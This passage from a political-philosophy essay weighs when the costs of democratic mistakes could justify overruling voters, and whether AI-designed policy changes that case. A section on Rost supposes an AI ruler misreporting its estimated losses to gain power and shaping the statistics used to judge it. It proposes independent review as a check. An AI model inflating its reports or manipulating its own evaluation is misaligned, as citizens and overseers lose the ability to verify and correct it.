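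His argument is more convincing for poor countries, where growth does more than add comforts. One of his examples is South Korea, which in the early 1960s was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa. Suppose people need an average income of 3,000 to count on food and basic medical care, and a country starts at 1,500. It gets there in about 23 years at 3 percent growth and 35 years at 2 percent, so slower growth leaves people without things they need for nearly 12 more years. If the threshold ignores gains above a floor, all of this loss counts toward it, but none of the much larger shortfall in the invented democracy does, as long as everyone there already has enough.

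### Correcting mistakes at the next vote

A persistent gap lasts only as long as voters keep choosing it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, defend markets and democracy as a way to govern even the far future, partly because democracies correct their errors. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and every policy is provisional. Even voters who can't recognise the best policy in advance can notice that things are going badly and vote the incumbents out.

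Suppose there is a 25 percent chance at the end of each year that voters adopt the package. A persistent gap of 1 percent then lasts four years on average (1/0.25) and costs 4 percent of a year's income, or 16 billion, which is less than half the cost of the one-time sacrifice. The gap would cost more than the sacrifice only if the yearly chance of correction fell below 10 percent, and its expected total would exceed 100 billion only if that chance fell below 4 percent.

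The same arithmetic applies to anyone who might overrule the voters. Suppose a panel of experts has only a 5 percent chance each year of reversing a mistake of the same size, because no election can remove its members. Its mistakes would last 20 years on average and cost 80 billion each. To do better than the voters, the panel would have to make fewer than a fifth as many mistakes. Goldstein and Salib warn that bad policies could also last longer in a society without regular transfers of power, such as one under a very long-lived dictator.

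A disaster that happens only once may be much harder to correct. If a vote causes 5,000 deaths in a single year, and each life is valued at 8 million, the loss is 40 billion, the same as the one-time sacrifice. Unlike income, which can recover the next year, the lives can't be restored. A single vote that lets a fishery collapse may also leave a gap that no later vote can close. Voters have no second chance to prevent a loss that is permanent from the start, so there is more reason to overrule them at once than there would be for a persistent gap with the same expected total.

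Elections are less effective at correcting a compounding gap. When voters adopt the package, the shortfall stops widening, but it never closes unless the economy catches up. With a 25 percent chance of correction each year and a 4 percent discount rate, the compounding gap has an expected cost of about 350 billion, nearly nine times that of the one-time sacrifice.

Voters are also unlikely to notice slower growth. At 2 percent growth, incomes rise by 22 percent in ten years, so things would not seem to be going badly. Goldstein and Salib note that an economy growing at 3 percent would be more than 350 times larger in 200 years. At 2 percent it would be about 52 times larger, so people would have about a seventh of what they could have had but would still be much richer than people are today. They could discover their mistake by comparing their country with a faster-growing one, if one existed,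 but they would see no sign of it in their own lives.

The calculation for the persistent gap also assumes that the chance of correction stays the same however often voters say no. In fact, a long series of rejections is evidence that they won't change their minds. Suppose that at the outset there is a 90 percent chance that the electorate is open-minded, with a 25 percent chance of adopting the package each year, and a 10 percent chance that it is stubborn, with only a 2 percent chance. The gap should then last

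0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.6

years and cost about 34 billion, slightly less than the one-time sacrifice. After ten rejections in a row, the probability that the electorate is stubborn has risen to about 62 percent. The gap should now last another 32 years and cost another 130 billion, which is above the threshold. The 40 billion already lost plays no part in that figure, except that losing it has taught everyone something about the voters. This is probably the best way to adapt Locke's point to democracy.

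### When a lasting loss crosses first

The minister still can't recover 130 billion by overruling one vote. If she imposes the package for a year and the voters then repeal it, she recovers 4 billion. To recover the rest, she would have to overrule them year after year, wronging them each time. If we add up the losses over 32 years, we also have to add up the overruled votes, which still leaves 4 billion per vote. So a persistent gap doesn't usually cross the threshold sooner just because it lasts a long time.

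A lasting loss might cross the threshold sooner if one override were enough to end it. Perhaps the voters keep rejecting the package only because it is unfamiliar, and would keep it after seeing it work for a year. The minister would then recover most of the 130 billion by overriding a single vote. With *T* at 100 billion, she would need to be about 76 percent sure that they would keep it. But if she has good evidence for that, she can show it to the voters and ask them to approve a one-year trial, and she should at least try this before overruling them.

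The compounding gap crosses the threshold sooner under different conditions: a year of lost growth must leave a permanent shortfall, distant losses must count for nearly as much as present ones, and the package must actually raise growth. Weakening any of these can reverse the result. At a discount rate of 4 percent, one "no" costs 97 billion, but if the package has only an even chance of working, the expected loss is about 49 billion. If the economy also closes a tenth of the gap each year, the expected loss falls to 14 billion, well below the one-time sacrifice. And if everyone already has what they need, even the full 97 billion may be a gain voters are entitled to turn down.

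Some lasting losses meet these conditions much more easily than slow growth does. Suppose the voters suspend a nutrition programme for a year, and the 100,000 children born that year grow up to earn 10 percent less than they would have. At an average income of 40,000, each of them loses 4,000 a year, or 160,000 over a 40-year working life. Their combined loss is 16 billion without discounting, less than half the total for the one-time sacrifice. But the sacrifice costs each citizen 4,000 once, while each of these children loses 16 times the threshold of 10,000 per head. Even if the voters restore the programme the following year, that will not help the children who have already gone without it.

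## What changes when the better policy comes from an AI system?

The arithmetic doesn't depend on who designed the economic package. If a panel of economists had recommended it, *L* would be the same, and knowing best would give the panel no more right to rule than it gives the AI system. But many reasons for distrusting rule by experts are reasons for distrusting people. Experts have careers to protect, come disproportionately from certain groups, and may start to look down on everyone else. If an equal say matters mainly as a protection against such people, it may matter less when the alternative is rule by an AI system.

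Some citizens already seem open to replacing politicians with AI. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported doing so for at least some politicians. Support was above 75 percent in China, 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Britain.

### Rule without a ruling class

Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. It has data on what citizens want, but it decides how much those wishes should count. Lechterman thinks consistent instrumentalists would have to hand power to such a system once engineers had solved problems like bias and hacking.

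He suspects that people who defend democracy as a form of equality also face a problem. They object to monarchs and oligarchs because giving some people more power marks them as superior to the rest. But the algocrat isn't a person, doesn't live among the citizens and gets no privileges from them, so it could rule without creating a superior class.

If this is right, it lowers the threshold. Suppose an equal say is worth 100 billion in the invented democracy, and 70 billion of that comes from not ranking below one's fellow citizens. A loss would have to exceed 100 billion to justify economists in imposing the package, but only 30 billion to justify an AI system that created no such ranking.

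But somebody has to run the system. If the finance minister issues the decrees and a company's engineers decide when to retrain the model, they have a power that other citizens lack, and the full 100 billion applies. The lower figure would require putting the system beyond the control of ministers and engineers, and then nobody could correct it when it went wrong. Citizens could control it together by voting on its goals and on whether to keep it, but that would be a kind of democracy. So the lower figure seems to apply only to a system that nobody controls, which is the arrangement people have most reason to fear.

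Lechterman's argument also works better against some accounts of equality than others. Viehoff is concerned with unequal power between citizens, which a truly independent algocrat might avoid. But Christiano requires equality to be visible to everyone. As Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, citizens may be unable to tell whether a far more capable system is treating them as equals, even if it is.

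Lechterman mentions another possible defence of democracy, that people would feel alienated from a social world they had no part in making, however well it served them. He says it is unclear how much this matters, and that many people might accept the alienation in exchange for a large reduction in injustice. Even in existing democracies, someone who loses every vote may not see the law as her own work.

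### What a people can achieve

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, agrees that the most popular objections to rule by the competent don't apply to AI. Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that selecting voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased electorate. This objection seems not to apply to an AI ruler, which doesn't select voters. The AI could still be biased, however, because the texts it learned from favour some groups over others.

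Donahue has a different objection to every form of epistocracy, including rule by AI. He thinks none of them gives a people, as a group, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of "meaningful moral achievement". For example, if a country votes to tax itself to feed refugees, its citizens have done something admirable together. If an AI system imposed the same tax, individual citizens could still volunteer at refugee camps, but the country couldn't take credit for the decision.

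This value could support a threshold in the strict sense, where small losses don't count against a vote at all. On this account, achievement requires a real chance of failure. If someone stepped in whenever voters were about to make a minor mistake, such as one that would lose 4 billion, the voters would deserve little credit for getting things right.

But the same value does little to locate the threshold, and it protects each vote only weakly, because a record consists of many decisions. If an official overrules one vote in fifty, the people can still achieve something through the other 49. Donahue's word "adequate" suggests that they need enough opportunities, not necessarily as many as possible. That would also be a threshold, but one for how much voters still decide, regardless of the outcomes.

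Collective achievement is therefore probably just one more consideration against overriding a single disastrous vote, and a fairly light one, since a people that votes to close its food depots during a famine isn't achieving anything. It counts much more heavily against permanent AI rule, which would end the people's record of achievement altogether. Donahue thinks his objection should guide the use of AI in politics however good AI becomes at identifying correct decisions. If he means that no gap in outcomes could justify AI rule, he faces the same difficulty as the absolutist about torture.

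### Can citizens tell whether the gap is real?

Rost thinks theories of legitimate government tacitly assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds. A diligent citizen can follow even a judge's 200-page opinion. An AI system's reasoning might be inaccessible because it is opaque, meaning that nobody has the tools to inspect it, a problem engineers might fix. It might instead be incomprehensible, meaning that people could inspect every step and still not follow it.

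People don't always need to follow the reasoning behind a policy, because they can often judge it by its results. Hardly anyone understands a central bank's models, but everyone can see the inflation rate, and legislators can question the bank's governor or appoint a new one. Rost argues that judging by results requires a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Such an estimate is very hard to make when the ruler is far more capable than the people judging it. Its policies may have such wide effects that nobody can reconstruct the alternative, and it can anticipate and shape the statistics that people will use to assess it.

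A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature. Rost expects safeguards such as transparency and accountability to fail together under a vastly more capable ruler, because they all depend on someone being able to evaluate the ruler's performance independently.

Any gap test has a problem if only the AI system can estimate *B*, the value of the best alternative, because the people a vote is supposed to bind can't tell whether it still binds them. Suppose a vote costs 60 billion relative to that alternative, but the system reports 120 billion. National income is 400 billion either way, and nothing in anyone's life reveals the error. If crossing the threshold would transfer power to the system, or to the people who run it, they also have a reason to report the larger number. A single official figure would spare citizens from each having to judge whether the threshold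 had been crossed, but whoever produced it would decide which votes are binding.

Rost may exaggerate how much of an AI system's advantage would be incomprehensible. Rost argues that a system whose advantage comes from thinking that humans can't do would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways they could follow. But an answer can be much harder to find than to check. A system might search millions of shipping records and discover that an obscure port rule is causing a grain shortage, and a few economists might then confirm the finding in a week.

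So a gap test could count only the part of the loss that independent reviewers can confirm. If the threshold is 100 billion and the system reports a loss of 120 billion, but reviewers can confirm only 70 billion, the vote still binds. This test would miss some real losses, but most of them would be forgone gains, since reviewers can usually confirm hunger and deaths without an AI system's help.

Rost argues that the framework's conclusions about existing institutions are mixed. For example, central banks largely satisfy the demand for accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This is a reply to the suspicion that a framework built from democratic theory was always going to reject a superintelligent ruler. That suspicion matters less here because even a pure instrumentalist needs an independent way to find out what the results are.

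### Advice, answers and orders

Most AI systems that people consult about politics don't rule anyone. Han (2025), in *From Chatbots to Policy Makers*, classifies systems by whether their inputs come from citizens and whether their outputs are binding. His examples are:

| | Binding output | Non-binding output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic inputs | Enlightened preference voting | ChatGPT |
| Non-democratic inputs | Multivac | Fitbit, YouTube's algorithm |

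In an Isaac Asimov story, the computer Multivac decides elections after questioning one supposedly representative voter. In enlightened preference voting, all citizens state their preferences, take a political knowledge test and give some background information. A fixed procedure then works out what they would want if they were fully informed. Han plans to argue that only advisory systems with democratic inputs, and some limited kinds of binding ones, fit ideals such as self-government and political equality.

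The AI system in the invented democracy only gives advice. As long as voters can adopt its package at the next election, nobody is keeping the better policy from them, and the loss comes from their own refusals. This weakens the case for overruling them, because the obvious alternative is to persuade them. Each voter stood to gain 400 a year and still said no, which is some evidence that the system left out something they care about. The evidence is not very strong, since a single vote rarely changes the result and many people won't have studied the proposal.

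Persuasion has its own risks. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites experiments in which language models were about as persuasive on policy issues as human-written material. If officials told the system to win the vote by any means, a "yes" vote would be worth much less than one that followed honest advice.

Advice might also come to bind people even if no law requires them to follow it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considers superintelligent, and warns of "blind deference". The voters who keep rejecting the package clearly aren't deferring in this way, but an official with little confidence in her own judgment might start to sooner than they would.

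A country could go further and require officials to answer the advice. The finance minister might have eight weeks to accept each recommendation, amend it, or reject it with published reasons. Rost discusses a similar European Union rule for objections from national parliaments. If enough parliaments object to a proposed law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review it but may keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments.

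A duty to answer does not change who has authority. It also makes it harder for a government to avoid studying alternatives to a policy it likes, so citizens would have better estimates of *B*. Officials could respond with boilerplate, but voters and journalists could at least see that they had.

Binding decisions are different. Suppose 60 percent of citizens vote against the package, but a system of enlightened preference voting calculates that 55 percent would support it if fully informed. The system then adopts the package in the name of people who voted against it. The calculation may be right, but a citizen who voted against the package can no more check it than she can check *B*.

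Voters could also choose to give a system binding power, for instance over tariffs. Its tariff decisions would then have authority because voters had authorised the system to make them, and this authority wouldn't depend on any threshold. Rost worries that legislatures would keep delegating new areas as the system performed well. Each delegation would be democratic, but together they might leave voters with little to decide. Requiring voters to renew each delegation every few years would help, provided they could still judge the results.

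### How large are the gaps?

Hardly anyone has measured how much better off people would be if their governments followed an AI system's recommendations. Most available studies measure other things, such as whether the AI agrees with officials.

*Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank homeless people for services. The rankings had little or even negative correlation with the scoring systems officials use, and were worse at predicting who received services. AI has improved a lot since then, and the officials' scores may not be right either. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* gave six commercial models real bills from the Romanian Senate and compared their reasoning with the official explanatory memoranda, which it treated as the correct answers. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) compared AI recommendations with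 those in official reports. The two sets shared little wording, but language models judged them factually consistent. Two of the judging models gave higher scores to their own recommendations.

Studies of this kind can't find a positive *L*, because an AI system that had a better idea than the officials would lose points for it. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) avoids this problem by having three experts rank recommendations on Chinese social security without telling them whether a human or a model wrote each one. The experts could prefer the AI's advice, but their preference wouldn't show that the advice would leave anyone better off.

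The most useful numbers come from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026). Vivalt gave AI models the published plans for studies of economic interventions, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the results. She then compared the forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of them from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

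That accuracy is impressive but may not be enough for a gap test. Suppose incomes in the invented democracy have a standard deviation of 20,000. An error of 0.053 standard deviations is then 1,060 per person, more than twice the 400 each citizen would gain from a package worth 1 percent of income. Forecasts this accurate could identify a policy with a very large effect, but they couldn't establish that the voters were missing out on 4 billion a year.

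Vivalt's models also forecast the effects of interventions that researchers had already chosen, and didn't recommend any. She didn't ask people the same questions. She notes that where no trial exists, AI forecasts only need to improve on human ones to be useful. That is a reasonable standard for advice, because a minister who has to choose should use the best forecast available. But overruling an electorate should require more than a slight improvement on human forecasts.

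### Forecast gains and measured gains

A forecast gain is weaker evidence than a measured one, even when the forecaster is honest and skilled. One reason is that the package with the best forecast is likely to be one whose gain was overestimated. Suppose the AI system compares 100 packages, each of which would raise income by 1 percent, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest forecast gain will be about 6 percent on average. In the invented democracy, the system would report a loss of 24 billion when the real loss was 4 billion. If the threshold for overruling a tariff were 20 billion, the reported loss would exceed it and the real loss would not.

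A careful forecaster can correct for this if it knows how large its errors usually are. Vivalt found that the models estimated the size of their errors fairly well, since their stated ranges contained the true result about as often as they should have. But the models were forecasting trials, and a trial that gives job training to 2,000 people doesn't show what happens to wages when two million people get it. A national package may also contain dozens of policies that affect each other, and nobody has a long record of forecasts for such packages to check.

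When voters reject a package, they can't find out whether the forecast was right. But if three provinces agreed to try the package and economists compared them with similar provinces that hadn't, citizens could see a result without having to trust the system. This would also avoid much of Rost's problem with counterfactuals, as long as people outside the system's control chose the provinces and collected the statistics. If the system already ruled the whole country, there would be no such provinces left to compare.

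### Democracy and national income

Other studies estimate how democracy as a whole affects income. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often democratise after a slump, which can distort comparisons with countries that don't. To address this, they used three methods, including one based on waves of democratisation that spread through a region, and got similar results. A country that becomes a democracy has a GDP per head about 20 percent higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have had.

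If abolishing democracy had the reverse effect, income in the invented democracy would eventually be about 333 billion a year instead of 400 billion. An AI ruler would have to make up that 67 billion a year before it did any good. But the undemocratic governments in the data were run by people. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that democracy raises income partly through investment, economic reform, schooling and health care, and an AI ruler might provide those too. Their estimate is more relevant to the danger that AI rule would turn into rule by whoever controlled the AI.

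The estimate is also disputed. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, obtained a very similar result when they used a standard method on 148 of the countries. But that method assumes all countries share the same long-run growth rate. When they let countries follow different trends, the long-run effect of democracy became smaller and was no longer statistically significant. The data therefore can't rule out that democracy has no effect on income, though they don't show that it has none.

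In *The Curse of Democracy*, Narita and Sudo (2021) found the opposite effect in this century. By their median estimate, one standard deviation more democracy, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark on the index they used, reduced growth by about 2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2019. To separate cause from correlation, they used historical influences on democracy, such as how many European settlers died in each colony. These influences may also have affected growth in other ways, for example through disease or property rights, and Narita and Sudo accept that none is ideal. They reply that the likely errors would bias the estimates in different directions, yet five sets of influences produced similar results.

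If annual growth fell from 4 percent to 2 percent, income after 25 years would be about 38 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. This loss isn't directly comparable with the 20 percent gain, because the studies use different measures of democracy and cover different periods. But even with decades of data on democracies and dictatorships, economists still disagree about whether democracy makes countries richer or poorer, and there is no data on countries governed by an AI system.
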